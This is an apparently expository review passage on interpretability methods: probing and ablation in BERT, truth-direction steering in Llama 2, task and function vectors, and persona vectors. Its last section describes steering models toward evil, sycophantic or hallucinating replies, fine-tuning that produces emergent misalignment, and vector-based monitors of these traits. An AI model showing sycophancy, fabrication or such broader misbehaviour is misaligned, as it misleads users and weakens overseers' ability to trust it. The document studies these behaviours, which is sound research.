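There is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because removing it hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, so that BERT had to infer them from context, the damage was mostly to grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns dropped only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

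The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and removing random dimensions instead did nearly as much harm. With masked words, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal, which by the study's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

The phrase-boundary results show most clearly that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the property. The probe for phrase starts was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing the property didn't hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties. That result is fragile, because the rank correlation is about 0.6 if the effect is measured as the gap between the last two columns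 of the table, and six properties are too few to determine whether accuracy and effect are related.

Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the layer and on whether the words are masked. With masked words, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removal had the largest effect in the middle layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. A null result at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the property.

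### Removing more than the property

To check whether the ablation had removed more than the target property, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the ablation had removed other information too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when a property has its own coordinate, from which a probe could read it perfectly.

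In one of their examples, a researcher wants to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions. In the invented activations below, the first coordinate stores gender and the second stores profession. The sign of the first coordinate is enough to identify gender, but a probe trained to maximize the gap between the two groups will learn the direction $(1, 1)$, because the two people closest to the boundary also differ in profession.

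| Activation | After ablating the probe's direction | After ablating the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(3, -1)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| $(-3, 1)$ | $(-2, 2)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

Suppose the classifier uses only the second coordinate. After a researcher removes the probe's direction, the classifier can't decide two of the four cases, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. Kumar and colleagues criticize amnesic probing specifically for this problem. On real and synthetic datasets, they found that repeated removal destroyed more of the information the classifier needed as the property became more correlated with the task, until the classifier was guessing at random.

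The difference of means, $(4, 0)$, avoids the problem here because each gender has one person in each profession. With an unbalanced sample, it would tilt too. Even then, for a yes-or-no property, it is the only single direction whose removal gives the two groups the same mean, and once the means are equal, a linear probe cannot tell the groups apart. Marks and Tegmark take this result from a 2023 theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues.

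### Making a model accept false statements

Steering allows a more specific prediction than ablation. If a direction represents truth, adding it while a model reads a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models.

Besides their statements about cities, they wrote translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), negations, reversed comparisons, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also took three more varied sets of claims from earlier papers. A probe trained on such data might detect probable text instead of truth, so they added 10,000 passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, regardless of topic. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations but −0.89 in the negated translations.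 For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model expects "France", which would make the statement false.

They compared logistic regression and difference of means with contrast-consistent search. This method receives pairs of opposite statements, without being told which is true, and finds a direction that separates the members of each pair. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the three methods classified new datasets about equally well. Probes trained on comparisons in both orders classified more than 95% of the translations correctly. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

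To decide where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect on whether the model went on to call it true, so they steered there. Each test prompt contained two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new one for the model to label. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse. These are averages over the two kinds of change:

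| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Cities and negations | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in seven of the eight comparisons that used true and false statements. The gap was large in the smaller model but slight in the larger one, where logistic regression did better on cities alone.

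Part of the gap may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For logistic regression, this amounts to adding only the part of the difference of means that lies along the probe's direction. In the earlier film reviews, that part is $(2, -2)$, with a length of 2.8, while the full difference of means has a length of 4. So when a probe's direction differs from the difference of means, the added vector is also shorter.

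The direction for likely text, in the last row of the table, classifies truth poorly, but it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts more than any of the logistic-regression directions for truth did. A large steering effect therefore does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect arose because truth and probability are correlated in the translations, the only statements on which they tested steering. Testing it on the negated translations would separate the effects of truth and probability. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee a larger steering effect, since adding the reversed comparisons made the difference of means more accurate on translations but cut its effect in the smaller model from 0.75 to 0.40.

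A model could plausibly use a truth direction to improve its predictions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so the truth of earlier statements helped to predict later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions.

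### How often steering fails

An average effect can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted these failures in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each testing one behaviour. One set, for example, tests the model's preference for immediate rewards with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, they recorded layer 13 activations on 250 questions, once on the answer that showed the behaviour and once on the answer that didn't, and computed the difference between the two means. They then used this difference to steer the model on 500 other questions.

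On about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun examined the causes further in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and found two geometric measures of the training data that predict success. One is how well the individual pairs agree. Each question yields a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, their average is $(3, 0)$, and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the differences are just as long but mostly cancel, so the average is $(1, 0)$ and the cosine is only 0.32. Behaviours with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Individual differences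 were typically about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

The other measure is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m^{+} - m^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2)}}$$

Here $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the groups' average positions along the vector, and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are their variances. Vectors with a higher $d'$ also had larger effects and fewer reversals.

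Braun takes both results as a sign that some behaviours don't have a single direction. This is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Vectors that agree more also have a longer average, and Braun added the average without rescaling it, so the behaviours with the best agreement also had the largest vectors added. This could explain some of the difference in effect size, though it less obviously explains reversals.

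Logistic regression separated the two groups with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. However, Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifier, and with 4,096 dimensions even random labels would have looked separable. The small overlap therefore doesn't establish that this is another case of good detection and poor control.

Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of prompting for each behaviour, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem or was consistently best. Some of the resulting vectors for the same behaviour were almost at right angles (with cosines as low as 0.07), yet on average the vectors steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a particular vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

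### What an effect can show

Adding a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary text. Suppose a later layer responds only when the score $x \cdot v$ is above 10, and that on ordinary text the score stays between −3 and 3. Steering with $\alpha = 15$ raises every score above 10 and changes the output each time. Ablation sets the score to 0 and doesn't change the output, because the layer wasn't responding before the ablation either.

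Large values of $\alpha$ make this kind of mistake more likely because later layers then receive activations unlike any in training. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, acknowledge that edited activations may fall outside the model's usual range, but they expect such edits to be reasonable in practice because the residual stream is additive. They also found that interventions often made the model's text less coherent. Steering with persona vectors uses the same formula and has the same problem. Marks and Tegmark's scaling partly guards against it by basing the size of the edit on the distance between real groups of activations.

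Ablation can take activations out of range too. If the score on ordinary text runs from 8 to 12, setting it to 0 is a drastic change. A gentler version sets it to its average by computing $x - ((x - \mu) \cdot v)\,v$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation. For steering, the equivalent is to borrow the score of another real input, $y$:

$$x' = x + (y \cdot v - x \cdot v)\,v$$

The score is then one that the model really produces, but it may still be unusual given the rest of the activation. Copying the whole activation from another input, as Marks and Tegmark did with statements about Toronto and Chicago, reduces this problem. But it also changes the city and everything else that differs between the two statements, so it can't show that truth was what mattered.

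## Task vectors: moving a task from one prompt to another

Copying a whole activation from one prompt into another works better for studying tasks than for studying truth, because researchers can choose prompts that differ in almost nothing except the task. A language model will usually answer "Cairo" when given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", but usually not when given only "Egypt →", because nothing in the shorter prompt indicates that the answer should be a capital. If copying an activation from a prompt with examples into one without them makes the model answer "Cairo", the activation must contain some information about the task.

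### The dummy query

The obvious activation to copy is the one at the last arrow, but by the middle layers it may already contain "Cairo", since the attention heads can read "Egypt". Hendel and colleagues therefore replaced the real query with a dummy one. For capitals, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" and save the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$.
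2. Run the model on "Egypt →" and overwrite the activation at the arrow after layer $L$ with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

In the second run, the model can read "Egypt" but not the examples. The saved activation comes from a prompt that didn't contain "Egypt", and any trace of "Lima" in it can only make the answer worse. Hendel and colleagues also tried stopping the arrow from attending to the query, but that worked poorly.

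They compared three conditions: the query alone, the query with the task vector, and the full prompt with examples. They used 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or giving the next letter of the alphabet, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose $L$ for each model on separate data. The accuracies for country to capital in four of the models were:

| Model | Query alone | Task vector | Full prompt |
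|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Averaged over all the tasks, the task vector kept about 80% to 90% of the full prompt's accuracy, but the results varied widely between tasks. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case with 100% accuracy when the prompt included examples, but only 46% with the vector. When the task was to give the next letter of the alphabet, accuracy was higher with the vector (100%) than with the examples (86%).

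When the prompt contains examples, the model might still use them directly instead of this code. To check, Hendel and colleagues left the examples for one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another. After examples that asked for the last letter of a list, the model normally gave the last letter 95% of the time. With the vector for "first letter" patched in, it gave the first letter 78% of the time. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers evidently get the task mostly from the activation at the arrow, at least on tasks this simple.

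### Ten attention heads

Much of the activation at the arrow may be unrelated to the task. To find the part that is related, Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's 448 attention heads (16 in each of 28 layers) one at a time.

For each task $t$, they first computed every head's average output at the last token over many correct prompts, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $j$ the head. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, giving prompts like "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Egypt →", from which the rule is hard to recover. They ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde p$, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

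$$\text{effect}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.16 once a head has its usual output back, that head's effect is 0.06. (The numbers are invented.) This kind of test is called causal mediation analysis. Averaging the effect over prompts and tasks gives every head a score, and the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top scorers:

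$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 heads for GPT-J and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The set is the same for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks such as capitals and antonyms. In GPT-J, most of these heads are in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attend mainly to the example answers.

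Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten examples.

| Model and added vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average activation of the layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
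| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The column without examples reports the harder test, because even shuffled examples show that the answers are capital cities. With no examples, GPT-J reached 83.2% on the country-to-capital task alone, but only 19.7% on putting verbs into the past tense.

The 9.5% for the layer's average activation looks hard to reconcile with the result of Hendel and colleagues, who recovered most of the full accuracy with a similar activation. But Hendel and colleagues replaced the arrow's activation, while Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing activation, and the two studies chose layers differently. Either difference could matter a lot. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) criticizes methods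 for varying widely in where and how they extract the vector, with no direct way to judge the result.

Function vectors also work in text that isn't formatted as a list of examples. Todd and colleagues put words into five ordinary sentence frames, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from under 3% to between 46% and 68%. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with text about tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam." With the English–French vector, the model sometimes translated the rest of the sentence as well as the intended word.

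### Which task, but not how

The capital vector might work simply by making the names of capitals more likely. It decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when the model's output layer is applied to it directly. Todd and colleagues tested this explanation by building vectors that decode to the same words but are otherwise unconstrained, and adding those in place of the capital vector.

| Task | Function vector | Matched on top 100 words | Matched on all words |
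|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For capitals, the dull explanation goes a fair way, since promoting a hundred likely words recovers more than half of the accuracy. (It's odd that matching all the words does worse, but both scores varied a lot between runs.) It does much less well for antonyms, and there is also a neat argument against treating the antonym vector as a fixed step between word meanings. Suppose that adding $v$ to "big" gave "small". Adding $v$ to "small" would have to give "big", so

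$$\text{big} + v + v = \text{big}$$

and $v$ would have to be zero. One antonym vector nevertheless works in both directions, so the layers above it must be doing something nonlinear with it. Consistent with this, function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains.

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program. The comparison seems about right, because the vector specifies which task to do and is small enough to move to another prompt, but it doesn't contain the capital of Egypt. The later layers have to get "Cairo" from "Egypt", and neither procedure shows how they do it. Hendel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, along with not knowing how the model builds the vector from the examples.

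### Adding and subtracting tasks

If vectors refer to tasks, it is natural to ask whether arithmetic on them produces new tasks. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task might be to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to give the first country's capital. The difference between the third and the first should then be something like "give the capital", which suggests a recipe for the capital of the last country:

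$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

Todd and colleagues tried the same recipe on eight tasks in GPT-J. These are six of the results, this time counting all questions:

| Apply to the last item | Ten examples | Function vector for the task itself | Sum of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
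| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On capitals, the sum even beat ten worked examples. But it failed on antonyms and French, and it recovered only about a third of the accuracy on plurals and past tenses, which the model handles well from examples. The vector extracted for the task itself did no better on plurals and past tenses, so at least part of the problem comes from compressing a list task into one vector, not from the arithmetic. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word and transforming it use separate mechanisms, so their vectors can be added. That explains the successes, but by the same reasoning past tenses should have worked too.

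### Does the model need these heads?

Restoring a head's output shows that the head can bring a task back, but testing whether the model normally depends on it requires ablation. Induction heads were a rival candidate, since researchers had credited them with most of in-context learning. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, they attend to "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

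Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head a function-vector score, using Todd and colleagues' method, and an induction score, based on how strongly it attended to the right place in a repeated sequence of random tokens. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score and the top 2% on the other had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. The top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

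That correlation affected the results of removing heads. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by fixing their output at its average, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples each, none of which they had used to score the heads. Removing either kind of head hurt performance, but removing function-vector heads hurt it more. They then removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

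Earlier researchers had reason to think otherwise, because they often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads does hurt performance more in all but the smallest models. But a head can help a model use a long text without helping it work out a rule from ten examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the better function-vector mechanism. This is plausible, but the order of events alone doesn't establish it.

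Two later papers complicate the count of heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes heads that support the right answer from heads that suppress it, and ablates the two groups separately and together. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) picks heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from what an average would predict, without searching for heads that restore the answer. Of the ten heads it picked, 7 to 10 stayed the same when it used different prompts.

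### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

Pretrained models have seen so much text that it's hard to say why they form task vectors. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on invented tasks. In one task, each prompt had its own hidden weight vector $w$ with six entries. The model saw pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = w^\top x$, then predicted $y$ for a new $x$. Here the task vector has to encode $w$.

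A three-layer model formed a task vector in experiments by Yang and colleagues. When they moved an activation from a prompt with examples to one without, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The model still did somewhat better with the examples in its prompt. The vector was clearest at moderate depths and around the point where extra examples stopped helping, and after that it tended to fade. In deeper models the information spread over several layers, and in an eight-layer model the extracted vector was almost useless, although the model still learned well from examples. So a model can learn in context without keeping the task in a single movable activation, and failing to find a task vector doesn't show that the model hasn't worked out the task.

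Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that encourages the model to form a task vector at a chosen layer. For each prompt, they took the activation at that layer, inserted it into a prompt with no examples, and penalised the error there as well. When they chose a middle or later layer, the inserted vector worked nearly as well as the examples. Ordinary in-context learning on the invented tasks stayed about the same, and the models did as well or better on unfamiliar prompts. The clearest gain came when the rule changed partway through the prompt, and in two artificial languages the models also handled wrong labels better. A compact representation of the task may therefore help a model, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce one.

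The format of the prompt also mattered. Pretrained models seem to encode the task at the arrow between question and answer, but Yang and colleagues' models formed task vectors only when nothing separated $x$ and $y$. Yang and colleagues think this is because an arrow has meaning for a pretrained model but is only padding for theirs.

### A task vector as a single example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed a testable explanation in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that a task vector acts as one worked example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. The paper's ICLR 2026 abstract describes it more loosely, as a single example "distilled" from the originals.

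The argument starts with a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$, one such layer can estimate a matrix that maps inputs to outputs, up to a scaling factor, and apply it to the query:

$$\hat W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Let "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$, and let the task be to switch the case of a letter, so that the examples are a → A and A → a. Then

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

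which turns each letter into the other. Now merge the examples into one by averaging them. The average input is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and so is the average output, which gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying this to either letter gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, halfway between the two. Unequal weights don't help, because a matrix built from one example has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector. Dong and colleagues prove that such a matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

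They tested the prediction on Llama-7B by combining simple tasks with their inverses. The first column in each pair shows results with ten examples in the prompt, and the second shows results with the task vector.

| Task | Forward | Inverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
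| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The letters give the clearest evidence. The examples alone give perfect accuracy, while the task vector produces the right letter but gets upper or lower case right only at chance level. Some other rows are less convincing because the model also does poorly with the full prompt. Copying a letter and giving an antonym were the exceptions, with task-vector accuracies of 0.98 and 0.73. Dong and colleagues match these to the permitted cases $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

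The prediction was confirmed, but the derivation also implies failures that don't occur. If we add a second pair of letters, b and B, on axes of their own, the merged one-way examples a → A and b → B would give a blend of A and B for either input. By the same reasoning, a task vector for capitals should produce the same mixture of capitals for every country, but it doesn't. A pretrained model must get the individual pairs from its weights, while the vector only specifies which relation to use.

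This objection doesn't rule out the looser version of the conjecture. A prompt with the single example "a → A" suggests using capitals, so it gives the model no reason to turn "B" into "b". But "happy → sad" suggests opposites in both directions, which would explain why antonyms work even if their activations aren't exact negatives. Another possible explanation is that Llama has a ready-made procedure for antonyms but has to work out case-switching from the examples each time. Testing a model trained on case-switching might show which explanation is right.

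There is some direct evidence that the model mixes the examples. In Llama, attention from the last arrow spread over all the example answers just before the layer where the task vector works best. When Dong and colleagues perturbed one example at a time, perturbing later examples changed the vector more than perturbing earlier ones, as their theory had predicted. But the vector can work better than an ordinary example. On grammatical tasks, Llama-13B scored 85% with the vector and no examples in the prompt, compared with 56% with one ordinary example. On factual tasks the two were about equal.

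If one vector is worth one example, several should be worth more. Dong and colleagues therefore put examples back into the prompt and replaced the activation at every arrow, each with a task vector from a different set of examples. These are the accuracies in Llama-13B on the mixed tasks:

| Examples in the prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
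| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added one or two percentage points. The number of ordinary examples also increases with each row, and this helped more than the extra vectors did. With no examples, a single vector scored 50.7%. If the rank of the mapping were the only obstacle, five vectors should have made a bigger difference.

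### Numbers, layers and other limits

Selecting a relation that the model already knows is different from specifying a new one exactly. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, tested whether vectors can specify new functions, using numerical regression, where every prompt has its own function. They trained small transformers on such prompts up to a certain length, then gave them longer ones, on which in-context learning breaks down. Function vectors and a related method didn't restore accuracy on linear functions, sparse linear functions or small neural networks. This is a severe test, since even a vector that describes the function perfectly might not help a model that can't handle positions beyond its training length. Yang and colleagues found that a vector carried $w$ fairly well between short prompts, so the two results together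 suggest that numerical tasks are difficult for these methods but not impossible.

Saglam and colleagues' solution is to stop treating all the chosen heads alike. They give every head in the model its own weight $\omega_{\ell j}$, and add a separate vector at each layer:

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights, with the model frozen, until the vectors produce the right answers. This reportedly works on both regression and text. It also spares researchers from choosing heads and layers. Hendel and colleagues had to search for the best layer in each model, and in Yang and colleagues' small models the best layer changed with the task. But a vector fitted to produce right answers is weaker evidence about the model than one read from its activations, because GPT-J has 448 weights to adjust and the fitted combination could be one that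 the model never uses.

Some tasks may have no compact representation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual methods fail on an artificial language of nested brackets, whose long-range structure can't be summarized compactly. It also attributes some of the contradictory results in the literature to competing definitions of a task vector. Averaging across prompts can also hide differences between them, so *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a function vector from each prompt separately.

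Results also vary between models for no obvious reason. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the function vector for mapping a country to its capital scored 1.00 in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and 0.48 in a base version of Mistral. For capitalising a word, the scores were 1.00 and 0.06. The models in this comparison are old and small next to the strongest systems of 2026. Yin and Steinhardt's trend suggests that function-vector heads would matter at least as much in larger models, but the largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. Nearly all of the tasks have answers of a word or less, and Hendel and colleagues expected that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, might need more than one vector.

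## Persona vectors: extraction, steering and fine-tuning experiments

A character trait shows up over a whole reply rather than in a one-word answer, and someone has to judge whether it is there. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated both the collection of replies and the judging, in work that Anthropic announced in August 2025. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

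### Extracting a sycophancy vector

For sycophancy, the procedure might start from the trait description "telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true". A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt might tell the model to agree with the user whatever the evidence, and the other to give its honest view. The language model also writes questions that allow either kind of answer. One from a later study, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower.

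Chen and colleagues pair five sycophantic prompts with five honest ones and have the model answer 20 questions under each, which gives 100 combinations of prompt and question per side. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The researchers keep answers given under sycophantic prompts only if they score high, and answers given under honest prompts only if they score low. At each layer, they average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract the mean for the honest answers from the mean for the sycophantic ones to get a vector $v$. They use the vector from the layer where steering brings out the trait most strongly, usually in the middle or later part of the model.

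The filter removes answers that ignore the instruction. Such answers had contaminated the training data for Kumar's deception probes. But every sycophantic answer that passes the filter followed an instruction to be sycophantic, so the vector may partly represent the instruction. Tests on prompts without such instructions are therefore important.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A researcher has to name the trait first, so the method can't discover traits nobody thought of. The model must also show the trait when prompted, and every result depends on what the judge counts as the trait. They tested only two models of modest size, mostly on single questions instead of long conversations.

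### Steering, and reading the vector before the reply

The first test was to add each vector to the models' activations while they generated text. With the "evil" vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. With the sycophancy vector they flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector they invented information. Adding the vectors can therefore cause the traits, but this doesn't show that the models use these vectors without steering.

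The second test used the vectors as detectors. Chen and colleagues combined various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Before the model replied, they measured the projection of the activation at the end of the prompt onto the trait's vector. The judge then scored the reply. The projection predicted the trait well, even though the vector came from activations on responses rather than prompts. The researchers suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so activations from recent text predict what comes next, but they say the mechanism is unclear.

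But much of the correlation came from differences between the system prompts, and it was weaker among replies that followed the same kind of prompt. For example, suppose three system prompts produce average projections of 1, 5 and 9 and average trait scores of 10, 50 and 90. Each prompt has four replies, one for each combination of a projection 1 above or below that prompt's average and a trait score 10 above or below its average. The correlation is 0.91 across all 12 replies but zero within each prompt.

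In that case the vector would only distinguish between the system prompts, which a developer can read anyway. A monitor is most useful when it can pick out a sycophantic reply from many produced under the same ordinary instructions, so the weaker correlation matters more for deployment.

### Shifts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen dataset, can change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues built datasets to bring this about. One of them contained nothing worse than wrong answers to mathematics problems, yet models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic as well as more prone to hallucination. (Related work calls such a spread from one narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.)

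To measure the change inside the model, they compared its average activations on the same prompts before and after training:

$$\text{shift} = \left(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}\right) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Models that fine-tuning had moved further along a trait's vector also showed more of the trait, whether or not the dataset was meant to teach it. This change was in the weights, so the vector reflected more than an instruction in the system prompt.

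The same projection can flag bad data before any training. For each prompt $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the reply in the dataset and $y_i'$ the reply that the model would have written itself. With $\bar h(x, y)$ for the average activation over the tokens of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\bar h(x_i, y_i) - \bar h(x_i, y_i')\right) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

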